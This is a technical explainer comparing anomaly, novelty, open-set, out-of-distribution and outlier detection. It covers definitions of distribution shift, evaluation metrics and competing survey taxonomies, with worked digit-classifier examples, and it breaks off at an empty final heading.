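# Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set and Out-of-Distribution Detection in a Unified Taxonomy

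## What are these detectors asked to do, and what counts as a shift?

Anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and outlier detection all aim to find data that differ from a system's training data or from most of a collection. A food classifier should reject a selfie instead of classifying it as a dish, and driving software should hand control to the driver when it encounters something on the road that was absent from its training data. Both examples come from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that places these five areas of machine-learning research in one framework. The areas developed in isolation, and readers have long confused their definitions.

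### A classifier that cannot decline

For any image, a neural network that classifies handwritten digits computes ten raw numbers called logits, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A final step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all ten exponentials, so the probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. Given the letter R, the network still spreads all of its probability over the ten digits and outputs the most likely one. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes this geometrically as the softmax dividing the whole input space into a fixed number of classes, although the training examples occupy only some of it.

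The exponential makes matters worse because it turns a modest excess in one logit into near-certainty. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top probability is 69%, and if the tenth rises to 5, it is 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The top probability averaged 92% on typeface letters, 86% on handwritten characters and 91% on random noise. It also averaged 86% on digits that the network misread, so a value near 86% does not by itself distinguish a misread digit from a handwritten character that isn't a digit.

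This design relies on the closed-world assumption. In logic, this means presuming that any statement not known to be true is false. For classifiers, Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, take it to mean that every class in the test data has already appeared in training. A program that collects documents on a few topics from a much broader source will constantly encounter documents on other topics, so returning the likeliest of the m known topics is not enough. Fei and Liu add an (m+1)th answer, "unknown".

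Yang and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for the assumption that test data are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. If a model is trained on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers violate this assumption because they look so different from the training samples, but they satisfy Fei and Liu's version because the digit classes are the same.

Vision-language models learn from internet-scale data, but they still assume that every object belongs to a finite list of classes, because they match an image against class names that the user supplies as text. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, found that these models frequently give an object one of the listed names even when its class is not on the list. Making the list longer and longer lowered performance both on the task itself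 and on handling unknown objects.

### Scores, thresholds and how researchers grade them

A detector adds the missing option to decline an input. In the usual design, set out in *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), a function s gives each input x a single score s(x). The detector accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) if s(x) is at least some threshold τ, and otherwise rejects it as out-of-distribution (OOD). A higher score here means the input is more familiar, though some papers reverse the sign. Hendrycks and Gimpel use one of the simplest scores, the top softmax probability.

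Here are ten invented inputs to the digit reader, five digits and five letters, in order of score.

| Input | Score | Known class? |
|---|---|---|
| clear 3 | 0.99 | yes |
| clear 8 | 0.97 | yes |
| letter O | 0.96 | no |
| clear 5 | 0.94 | yes |
| slanted 2 | 0.88 | yes |
| letter S | 0.81 | no |
| letter B | 0.70 | no |
| smudged 4 | 0.62 | yes |
| letter K | 0.55 | no |
| letter W | 0.41 | no |

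A threshold of 0.85 accepts four of the five digits and one letter, the O, which looks much like a zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 accepts all five digits but also three letters. No threshold separates the digits from the letters perfectly, so it helps to have a performance measure that does not depend on choosing one.

One such grade, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Five ID digits and five OOD letters make 25 pairs. All five digits score higher than K and W, four score higher than S and B, and two score higher than O, so 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

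FPR95 instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. With only five digits, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.62 and the detector also accepts O, S and B, giving an FPR95 of 60%. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, count ID inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. This can mislead readers used to medical tests, where "positive" means the test found what it was looking for. AUROC avoids the problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

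AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts, because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs. If the smudged 4 had scored 0.85, FPR95 would have fallen from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.88. The same pattern appeared in real results when Liang and colleagues rescaled the logits and slightly altered each image before scoring it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and tested against crops from another image collection, AUROC rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%, while FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

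Neither grade depends on how often strange inputs occur. If one input in a thousand is a letter, a threshold that accepts 95% of digits will reject about fifty digits and at most one letter per thousand inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, so they also reported a measure based on precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly.

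### New conditions, new classes, new proportions

The example so far has been letters among digits, but data can change in other ways. In the standard notation, an input X and its label Y have a joint distribution P(X,Y). This distribution determines P(X), how often each input occurs; P(Y), how often each label occurs; P(Y|X), the probability of each label given an input; and P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs with a given label. It factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). The new data have joint distribution P'(X,Y), and a distribution shift is any difference between P(X,Y) and P'(X,Y).

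In covariate shift, inputs look different but keep their class labels, as *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on detection in images, formulates it. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) For the digit reader, photographs of digits on house fronts are an example. Such inputs are OOD with respect to the distribution of images but ID with respect to the distribution of labels. They are usually called covariate-shifted ID, which follows the label distribution.

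Most detection researchers use "semantic shift" to mean inputs whose true class is not among the training classes, such as letters given to the digit reader. Letters are near-OOD because they resemble digits, while a photograph of a beach would be far-OOD.

Under label shift, the proportions of known classes, P(Y), change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, if each digit made up 10% of the training data and a new batch is 70% sevens, each seven is still ordinary and only the batch as a whole is unusual. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. A clinic trains a pneumonia predictor on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease, and in January the predictor suddenly flags 5% of patients. In an outbreak, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same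 on an X-ray as before.

In the classical definition of covariate shift, by contrast, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. Lipton and colleagues show that this assumption fails in an epidemic, when the probability of pneumonia rises for a patient about whom only a cough is known. P(Y|X) also changes in the batch of sevens, even though people write each digit the same way as before. Suppose a stroke is equally likely to come from someone writing a 1 or someone writing a 7. In the training data it is a 7 half the time. In the new batch, where sevens are 70% and each other digit about 3.3%, it is a 7 with probability 0.70/(0.70 + 0.033), or roughly 95%.

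For a perfectly clear image, however, P(Y|X) is 0 or 1 both before and after the shift. If all the images were clear, the batch of sevens would satisfy the classical definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. The equations alone therefore can't distinguish the two, and one also has to know whether the class frequencies or the appearance of the images changed.

### What is the label of an R?

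P(Y|X) is even harder to use once a new class appears. Suppose the training data are images of the ten digits and X is an image of the letter R. The probabilities over the digits must sum to one, yet the right value for each digit is zero. If we add the alphabet to the labels, R has a probability of 1 in the new data. But the training data contained no such image, and a conditional probability given something that never occurs is undefined. We therefore have to assume a value for it, and that assumption determines whether P(Y|X) has changed. If we assume that people would have called this shape an R at training time too, P(Y|X) has not changed and the letters count as classical covariate shift. If we assume that everything in the training world was a digit, P(Y|X) has changed.

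Strictly, the house-front photographs have the same gap, since nothing like them occurred in training either. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, observe that adapting a classifier to new data is impossible in general, because the old and new distributions may not share support (the set of inputs that can occur). They explain that most of the theory therefore requires the new support to lie inside the old, whereas much experimental work breaks that rule and relies on the intuition that things keep their meaning from one setting to another. This intuition is easy to accept for a photographed 7, because the right answer is on the classifier's list, but it doesn't help with an R, which has no right answer on the list.

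### A formula that catches too much

Many papers write semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P'(Y), as Yang and colleagues do throughout their survey. Letters satisfy this formula, but so does the batch of sevens, where the probability of a 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and no new class appears. The survey also states that OOD samples should have no labels in common with the training data, and this condition excludes the batch of sevens.

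Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky require Y_tr ∩ Y_te = ∅, where Y_tr is the set of training labels and Y_te is the set of test labels. This means that every label in the test set had probability zero in training. Taken literally, it describes a test set containing only new classes. A digit reader in use would get letters mixed in with digits, so the two sets would overlap. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) handles such mixtures by defining the new classes as the test labels that are not among the training labels. It sets label shift aside as a separate problem that needs other assumptions and tools.

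One model can cover both changing class frequencies and a new class. In the "open set label shift" of Garg and colleagues, the frequencies of k known classes may change freely while their appearance, P(X|Y), stays fixed, and one new class may occur. The new class is defined only by having had zero probability in training. If it is also absent from the new data, the model reduces to ordinary label shift.

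Treating a new class as label shift can make a classifier worse. Lipton and colleagues' method for correcting label shift estimates the ratio of each label's new frequency to its old one. This ratio doesn't exist for a new class, whose old frequency is zero, so they assume that every label in the new data also occurred in training. The method still returns an estimate when that assumption is false. For example, a classifier that reads digits perfectly might be given 100 of each digit plus 250 capital Os, and read every O as a zero. If zeros were 10% of the training data, the method would estimate that they had risen to 28% (350 of 1,250), when their true share is 8%. The correction would then make the classifier even more likely to label an image as zero. Garg and colleagues say that traditional label-shift techniques break when an unseen class appears, and give COVID-19 as an example.

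### One term, several definitions

Recent papers do not agree on what the term means. *ImageNet-OOD*, *ClusterMine* and Jaziri and colleagues all use it to mean new classes and give a formal condition that matches. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still uses the formula in which label frequencies change, but then explains it in terms of unseen classes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of three-dimensional sensing, also refers to changes in P(Y), and adds that these often introduce new categories or alter existing ones.

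*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) instead defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), although its abstract describes it as the emergence of novel classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term for any change in the labels over time, and divides it into concept shift, where the meaning of a label changes, and label shift. Its example of label shift is a new class joining two old ones, which Lipton and colleagues' definition of label shift rules out.

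The table applies the competing conditions to three cases. In the last, a concept shift, a post office rules that sevens without a crossbar now count as ones.

| Condition for semantic shift | Letters | Mostly sevens | Uncrossed sevens become ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data include classes absent from training | yes | no | no |
| Label frequencies change | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of a label given the input changes | depends on how one fills the gap | yes, for ambiguous images | yes |
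| Either of the last two | yes | yes | yes |

From here on, semantic shift means the appearance of inputs whose true class is not among the training classes. Label shift means that known classes change in frequency and no new class appears. This narrow sense of semantic shift is more useful for detection because it picks out the inputs for which the classifier has no correct label. Under label shift, a digit classifier that receives an unusual number of sevens can still label them all correctly.

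### The same picture, two kinds of shift

Even the narrow definition depends on the chosen labels. If a classifier sorts dogs by breed, a photograph of an unlisted breed is a semantic shift because its true class is missing. For a classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "cat", the same photograph is a covariate shift because the animal belongs to a known class but its breed is new. Tamang and colleagues use a fox as their example of a new class for a dog-or-cat classifier, but if the labels were "canine" and "feline", the fox would belong to a known class and only its appearance would be new. Likewise, if a program learned to classify boxes on a form as filled in or blank from examples containing digits, a box containing an R would still belong to the "filled in" class.

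The written labels do not always settle whether an input is a new class or a covariate shift, either. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that is shown a cat. According to the labels, the cat is a new class. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case "animal" is a sensible answer and the cat is a covariate shift within that class.

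They ran into this problem while assembling images from genuinely new classes to test classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Their candidates came from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose classes are arranged in a tree of word meanings. An earlier test set had counted "pastry dough" as new although "dough" was a training class, so they removed every class above or below a training class on the tree. They also removed everything under "organism", because the tree does not connect "herbivore" with "cattle". For cases like the cat, they assumed the most general boundaries that the training classes would allow. They found the common ancestor of each pair of classes and widened each class to the branch just below one of those ancestors. If the training classes were dogs and vehicles, "dog" would widen to something like "animal", and the cat would no longer count as new.

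They judged by eye the cases the tree could not settle, spending 20 hours choosing classes and another six on a final review, and ended with 637 classes and 31,807 images. They excluded violas, for example, because people can hardly tell a viola from a violin, which is a training class, in a photograph unless the two are side by side to compare their size.

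## How does the unified taxonomy sort the five research traditions?

The five traditions began with different problems. Outlier detection, the oldest, began with the statistical problem of what to do with a measurement that does not fit the rest. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, date the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote a 1969 definition under which an outlier appears to "deviate markedly from other members of the sample in which it occurs". Each observation is compared with the rest of its own sample, so there is no separate training set. Salehi and colleagues point out that the definition does not specify how to measure deviation or how much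 counts as "markedly".

Anomaly detection uses much of the same statistics for a different purpose. Analysts often treat an outlier as noise and delete it before analysis, whereas an anomaly is often what they are looking for, such as a fraudulent payment, a network intrusion, a damaged part or a cancer patient who survives unusually long. Examples of anomalies are scarce and rarely cover every kind, so researchers usually model the normal data and flag whatever deviates from the model. Ruff and colleagues formalize this by giving normal data a probability density p⁺(x) and defining an input x as an anomaly if p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ. This requires most normal data to lie in a fairly compact region. A standard normal distribution, for example, extends over the whole number line, but about 95% of it lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

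People use novelty detection to find inputs that are new and worth learning from. They keep these inputs for closer study or use them to extend the model, for instance in planetary exploration or in systems that add new classes over time. Yang and colleagues explain that users do not usually suspect novel inputs of being faulty or fraudulent.

Open-set recognition, which Walter Scheirer and colleagues formulated in 2013, addresses a limitation of standard classifiers, which assign every input to a class they learned, even when it belongs to none of them. An open-set classifier must still identify inputs from the classes it learned, called "known known classes", and also reject inputs from "unknown unknown classes", which appear only after training.

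Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and trace the field to Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline, which appeared online in 2016 and at a conference in 2017. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data, without specifying how it had to differ.

### Four questions

Yang and colleagues sort these traditions by whether the shift to detect is covariate or semantic, whether the ID data contain one class or several, whether the system must also classify ID inputs, and whether the setting is inductive or transductive. An inductive detector learns from a training set and then judges new inputs as they arrive, while a transductive one receives all the data at once and picks out the outliers.

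In the taxonomy, detecting covariate shift is called sensory anomaly detection. All inputs show the same kind of object, and the detector looks for surface differences. Yang and colleagues list applications such as detecting forged artworks, manipulated photographs and faulty products. The most popular benchmark is MVTec-AD, a collection of industrial inspection images.

If the target is a new class, the name of the task depends on the number of known classes. Suppose a detector learns only from images of the digit 3 and must then reject the other nine digits. Researchers run this test ten times, using a different digit as the normal class each time. Yang and colleagues call the task both semantic anomaly detection and one-class novelty detection, because they consider the two equivalent. If the detector instead learns from the digits 0 to 5 and must reject 6 to 9, the task is multi-class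 novelty detection. The detector still only has to separate known from new, but it can use class labels in training, which a one-class method does not have.

Open-set recognition can use the same split of six known digits and four new ones, but the system must also label the known digits correctly. A system that accepts every digit from 0 to 5 and rejects the rest, but mislabels half of those it accepts, would be a perfect novelty detector but a poor open-set recogniser.

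The taxonomy's four questions have the same answers for OOD detection as for open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues hold that the two fields solve the same problem, though not everyone agrees. Open-set benchmarks split one dataset by class, whereas OOD researchers train on a whole dataset and take the unfamiliar inputs from others. A typical pair is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

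The tasks described so far are inductive, while outlier detection is transductive. A benchmark for it might mix a small fraction of other digits into a set of 3s. The detector has to find the other digits without ever seeing a clean set of 3s.

| Task | Shift to detect | Known classes | Must classify them? | Setting | Typical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate | treated as one | no | inductive | product defects in MVTec-AD |
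| Semantic anomaly detection, or one-class novelty detection | semantic | one | no | inductive | one digit against nine |
| Multi-class novelty detection | semantic | several | no | inductive | six digits against four |
| Open-set recognition | semantic | several | yes | inductive | six digits against four, plus accuracy on the six |
| OOD detection | semantic | several | yes, usually | inductive | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
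| Outlier detection | either | whatever the majority is | no | transductive | one digit with a few others mixed in |

The row for OOD detection includes "usually" because Yang and colleagues make an exception for density-based methods. These methods score an input by how probable it is under a model of the training data, which doesn't require a classifier.

Four questions with two answers each allow sixteen combinations, far more than the table contains. Some are missing because they make no sense, such as requiring classification when there is only one known class. Others describe systems that people might want. For example, a hospital could ask for a classifier that diagnoses scans but rejects any scan from an unfamiliar machine, even though the diseases are the same. This system combines covariate shift, several classes, required classification and an inductive setting, and no row in the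 table has that combination.

Yang and colleagues deal with such cases through an alternative definition of OOD detection, in which a detector should flag inputs to which the model either can't generalise or isn't meant to. For most image classifiers, this means detecting new classes, because users want the classifier to cope with new lighting or a new camera. With medical images, users may want a much more cautious system that answers only for inputs just like those in training. A game-playing program built for one environment is another exception. Yang and colleagues admit that research on detecting covariate shift is controversial, since other researchers try to make models perform well under such shift.

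The restriction to new classes also came after the field had started. Several of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests do involve new classes. For example, they trained a text classifier on 15 of 20 discussion topics and detected documents on the other five with an AUROC of 75%. But they also trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and counted product reviews as OOD, although a product review is still positive or negative. The AUROC was 95%. In another test, they mixed recorded speech with noise from airports, restaurants and trains, and detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC between 98% and 100%. The speakers were still clearly audible and said the same things as before.

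All three tests were called "out-of-distribution detection" in 2016. In the taxonomy, only the test with held-out topics counts as OOD detection, and the noisy speech is covariate-shifted ID. Yang and colleagues defend their narrower definition on the grounds that most later work on OOD detection looks for new classes. The definition is therefore a reasonable guide to recent papers, but it may not apply to older ones. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a revised version of the taxonomy.

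### A cut in a carpet and a dog among cats

The distinction between sensory and semantic anomalies predates the taxonomy. Yang and colleagues credit it to Ahmed and Courville's *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (2020). Ahmed and Courville objected to the habit of treating any other dataset as OOD, and argued that the cases of practical interest are those that differ in meaning, within a context the researcher has specified. Yang and colleagues adopted the distinction from the survey by Ruff and colleagues, where it is prominent.

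Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level features of data, such as the edges and textures in an image or the characters in a text, from high-level features, such as the objects and scenes in an image or the topics of a text. A sensory anomaly deviates at the low level, like a cut in the weave of a carpet or a typing error. A semantic anomaly deviates at the high level, like a dog in a collection of cats or a review posted in the wrong place.

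The two kinds of anomaly call for different features. A cut changes the texture directly, so fairly simple features may be enough to detect it. The dog is harder to detect. In the illustration, a white cat is closer to the dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats, so a detector that compares pixels would rate some of the cats as more anomalous than the dog. Detecting the dog takes features that separate cats from other animals, such as whiskers and slit pupils, and these are hard to learn from unlabelled images.

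The taxonomy classifies sensory anomalies as covariate shift and semantic anomalies as new classes, but the match is inexact. Ruff and colleagues describe an object's high-level features with two sets of variables, one for its class and one for properties such as shape, size and orientation, and they count a deviation in either as semantic. If all the normal cups stood upright, they would call a cup photographed upside down a semantic anomaly. Yang and colleagues would call this a covariate shift because the object is still a cup.

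As with the dog breeds, the choice of labels matters here. A carpet with a cut in it belongs to a known class if the label is "carpet", but to a new class if the labels are "sound" and "defective" and the training set contains only sound carpets. In the 2024 journal version of their survey, Yang and colleagues add that the two kinds of shift differ in whether the change is intended to alter only the inputs or the classes as well. This distinction is helpful for a benchmark, where someone chose what to change, but less so for factory defects, which nobody intended.

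Ruff and colleagues also note that some authors draw a finer distinction between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it comes from the distribution of cats but has a low probability. A new breed of cat is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed to cover a new region. Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, adopt these definitions using horses as the normal data, with a zebra as the anomaly, a small breed called the Falabella as the outlier and a new breed as the novelty. They reserve "OOD detection" for a classifier with several known classes, such as one that learned to classify animals and then receives a flower.

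These definitions do not match the table, where novelty detection means finding inputs from outside the training classes. A new breed of cat still belongs to the class "cat". Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction right after explaining it because, they argue, the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. They call every low-probability input an anomaly.

That is reasonable for someone choosing an algorithm, but it hides that the LaPerm is ID. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) makes the general point that detecting outliers is different from detecting inputs from another distribution, because the other distribution may contain no outliers. For example, if the normal data follow a standard normal distribution, a rule that flags everything beyond ±1.96 flags 5% of them, all of which are outliers but still ID. If a different process produces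 numbers with the same mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 0.1, almost all of them lie between −0.3 and 0.3, where normal data are densest, so the rule flags practically none. Using the normal data's density as the detection score gives an AUROC of (2/π) × arctan(0.1), or about 0.06, which is far worse than guessing.

### A second survey with different boundaries

The surveys by Salehi et al. and Yang et al. were published in the same year and share an author, Yixuan Li, but they distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection differently.

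Salehi and colleagues distinguish novelty detection from anomaly detection by whether someone has cleaned the training data. Every training example is normal in novelty detection, while the unfiltered data in anomaly detection may contain a few anomalies. They consider unfiltered data common in industrial inspection, where defects are rare but nobody has removed them all.

Contamination affects how a detector has to work. Many detectors rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The hope is that a network trained on normal inputs will rebuild those well and strange ones badly, so that the size of the error reveals the strange ones. If the training data contain anomalies, the network may learn to rebuild them too. One of the methods in the survey, a "robust" autoencoder, therefore splits the training data X into a part L that the network should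 rebuild and a part S that it may set aside. It minimises

‖L − D(E(L))‖ + λ‖S‖, subject to X = L + S,

where E is the compressing half of the network and D the rebuilding half. The second term is a penalty on setting data aside, and a larger λ makes it more expensive. The method alternates between training the network on the current L and working out a new S from what the network fails to rebuild. This relies on anomalies being rare. If half of the training data were defective, there would be no reason for the defects to end up in S.

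Salehi and colleagues define novelty detection, which they also call one-class classification, as the extreme case of open-set recognition in which only one class is known. In open-set recognition, a system trains on K of a dataset's N classes and is tested on all N. It must label inputs from the K known classes correctly and detect inputs from the other N − K. With the ten digits, for example, a system with K = 6 trains on six digits and must detect the other four. When K = 1, labelling is trivial because there is only one label, so the remaining task is to distinguish one digit from the other nine.

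This changes how some familiar tests are classified. When a detector learns from a clean set of 3s and has to reject other digits, Yang and colleagues call the task both semantic anomaly detection and one-class novelty detection. Salehi and colleagues call it only novelty detection, because the training set is clean. If the training set also contained a few unnoticed 8s, they would call it anomaly detection. Yang and colleagues mention that some authors allow abnormal training examples in anomaly detection, but they treat this as a nuance and don't classify tasks by it.

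As a second example, suppose a factory trains a detector on photographs of flawless products and then uses it to look for scratches on new ones. By the rule about clean data, this would be novelty detection, while Yang and colleagues would call it sensory anomaly detection. When a detector is trained on six digits and only has to label each input "known" or "new", Yang and colleagues call the task multi-class novelty detection. Salehi and colleagues could include it only by merging the six digits into one class called "normal".

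Both surveys' rules are valid because they record different facts. The kind of shift determines which features a detector needs, and contamination determines whether its training data is reliable. Someone building a detector for a factory needs to know both. The practical danger is that readers can't tell from the title "anomaly detection" whether a paper assumes a clean training set or a contaminated one. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that authors use the names interchangeably.

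### How many ways are there to be out of distribution?

Both surveys classify research by task. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, look instead at the data that researchers call OOD. They criticise the standard definition, under which data are OOD if they come from a different distribution than the training data. They worry that the term is ambiguous, so people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when it holds only in limited cases.

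*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) gives a definition of this type, p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x), before it divides OOD data further. On its own, the inequality holds even if the share of sevens only rises from 10% to 10.1%. Nobody would want an alarm for that change, but the inequality doesn't distinguish it from a set of beach photographs.

Farquhar and Gal propose four narrower types of OOD data, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Existing datasets provide natural examples of each.

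A transformed distribution could consist of artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* describes such a collection, in which every image keeps its original label.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) mentions three examples of related distributions: medical images from different hospitals, lane markings in different cities and speech in different accents. These are separate samples of much the same thing, not altered versions of the training data. The paper cites them as a reason to build models that keep working under such changes.

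The complement of a set is everything outside it, so a complement distribution for the digit reader could contain letters. The five discussion topics that Hendrycks and Gimpel held back from their text classifier are another example.

Researchers generate synthetic distributions from a formula. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes datasets simulated from a diagram of causes and effects. In one, an input feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance E², where E is a number that represents the environment. Changing E from 1 to 2 doubles the feature's typical size. The researcher therefore knows exactly what has shifted and by how much, which is almost never true of data from a new hospital.

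The complement type matches the taxonomy's rows about new classes. Transformed and related distributions would usually both count as covariate shift, but the difference between them matters. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Scans from another hospital may come from a different machine, but also from older patients with a different mix of diseases, so covariate shift and label shift can occur together, perhaps along with a disease that the first hospital never saw. A detector that works well on blurred images may therefore not work well on scans from a new hospital.

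The synthetic type doesn't correspond to any row because it describes how someone made the data rather than which part changed. A formula can produce either a new class or a new condition. Farquhar and Gal's types are thus better suited to describing a test set than to naming a task, and they offer researchers a template for stating the scope of the shift they studied.

### What fits badly and what is missing

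In Yang and colleagues' taxonomy, outlier detection differs from the other tasks in how it defines "in-distribution" (ID). The other tasks define ID through a training set, which is fixed before any new input arrives. In outlier detection, ID means whatever most of the data happen to be. In a collection of 95 images of threes and five of eights, the eights are outliers. If 500 more eights are added, the threes become the outliers, although the original images haven't changed. With equal numbers of each, there is no majority, so the definition doesn't identify either digit as the outlier.

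The kind of shift, which is the first criterion for classifying the other tasks, doesn't distinguish outlier detection either. Outlier detection includes finding both digits of the wrong class and badly smudged 3s, so only its transductive setting identifies it.

Outlier detection also differs in its uses. Yang and colleagues describe it as a step in cleaning a dataset before the main task, for instance when some training images collected from the web show the wrong thing. One can then evaluate the detector indirectly, by training a classifier on the cleaned data and measuring its performance. None of the other tasks is evaluated this way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recent deep-learning conferences publish little on outlier detection, but they include it partly because outliers are intuitively a type of OOD data and partly to familiarise readers with the term.

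Outlier detection and anomaly detection also overlap more than the table shows. The robust autoencoder finds anomalies hidden in its own training data, which is outlier detection, and then uses the trained network to check new inputs for anomalies, which is anomaly detection. Asking whether a system is inductive or transductive assumes that it does only one of these.

Yang and colleagues focus mainly on point anomalies, which are single inputs that are anomalous on their own, because these are the most common in practice and are enough to explain how the tasks differ. For contextual and collective anomalies, they refer readers to surveys such as the one by Ruff and colleagues.

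A contextual anomaly is a value that is anomalous only in a particular context. Hojjati and colleagues give the example of a speed of 120 km/h, which is normal for a car but not for a bicycle. Ruff and colleagues note that a daily mean temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. They handle such cases by replacing the density p⁺(x) with p⁺(x|t), the density of the value x given a context t.

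A detector that takes the context as part of its input, judging the pair "120 km/h, bicycle", fits the existing taxonomy and works for the bicycle, but it can fail elsewhere. The density of a pair is p(x|t) multiplied by the probability of the context, p(t). If only one weather reading in a thousand comes from Antarctica, p(x|t) is multiplied by 0.001 for every Antarctic reading, and an ordinary frost there could score as less familiar than a strange temperature in a place with many weather stations. Conditioning on the context removes that factor, but somebody has to decide what the context is. Hojjati and colleagues therefore make it part of the problem's formulation, while the taxonomy's four questions leave it out.

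Collective anomalies fit the taxonomy even less well, because the inputs are anomalous as a group, though each might look normal alone. One example is a rapid series of expensive card payments.

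## What changes when a whole dataset is judged instead of a single input?

Deciding whether one input is unusual is a different statistical problem from deciding whether a set of inputs came from the training distribution. If a hospital's new scanner makes every image slightly darker, each image may still fall within the normal range, even though a month of images taken together clearly differs from the training data.

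Jaziri and colleagues formulate OOD detection as a hypothesis test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) instead call a whole dataset OOD if its inputs follow a different distribution than the training inputs. By their definition, a dataset can be OOD even if no individual input in it looks odd.

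### A small shift and a lone outlier

Suppose the digit reader also measures the thickness of pen strokes, scaled so that thickness in the training data follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then people switch to new pens, and thickness follows N(0.5,1). The detection score is the negative of thickness, so thicker strokes count as less familiar.

This score is a poor detector for single images. The difference in thickness between a random new image and a random old one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC, which is the probability that the new image is thicker, is Φ(0.5/√2), or about 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A one-sided test at the 5% level flags images thicker than 1.645, which includes only about 13% of those written with the new pens.

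The mean of 100 independent images has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the 5% threshold drops to 0.1645. With the new pens, the mean is centred on 0.5, more than three standard errors above the threshold, and the test detects the change more than 99.9% of the time. About 44 images would be enough to detect it 95% of the time. Detecting a shift half as large at the same rate would take about four times as many.

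Now suppose the pens stay the same, but one image in a batch of 1,000 has strokes five standard deviations thicker than average. This moves the batch's mean by 5/1,000 = 0.005 standard deviations, while the standard error of the mean is about 0.03, so a test on the mean has practically no chance of detecting the image. A single-input detector finds it easily, because only about three ordinary images in ten million have strokes that thick.

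Averaging can also hide a change that affects only one group. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, notes that overall figures can stay stable while data drift within vulnerable patient populations. If strokes become half a standard deviation thicker for just 50 of 1,000 writers, the overall mean rises by 0.025, which is less than one standard error. The mean for those 50 writers rises by 0.5, about three and a half times its standard error of 0.14, but the operator would have to know which group to check.

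### Ordinary inputs in unusual numbers

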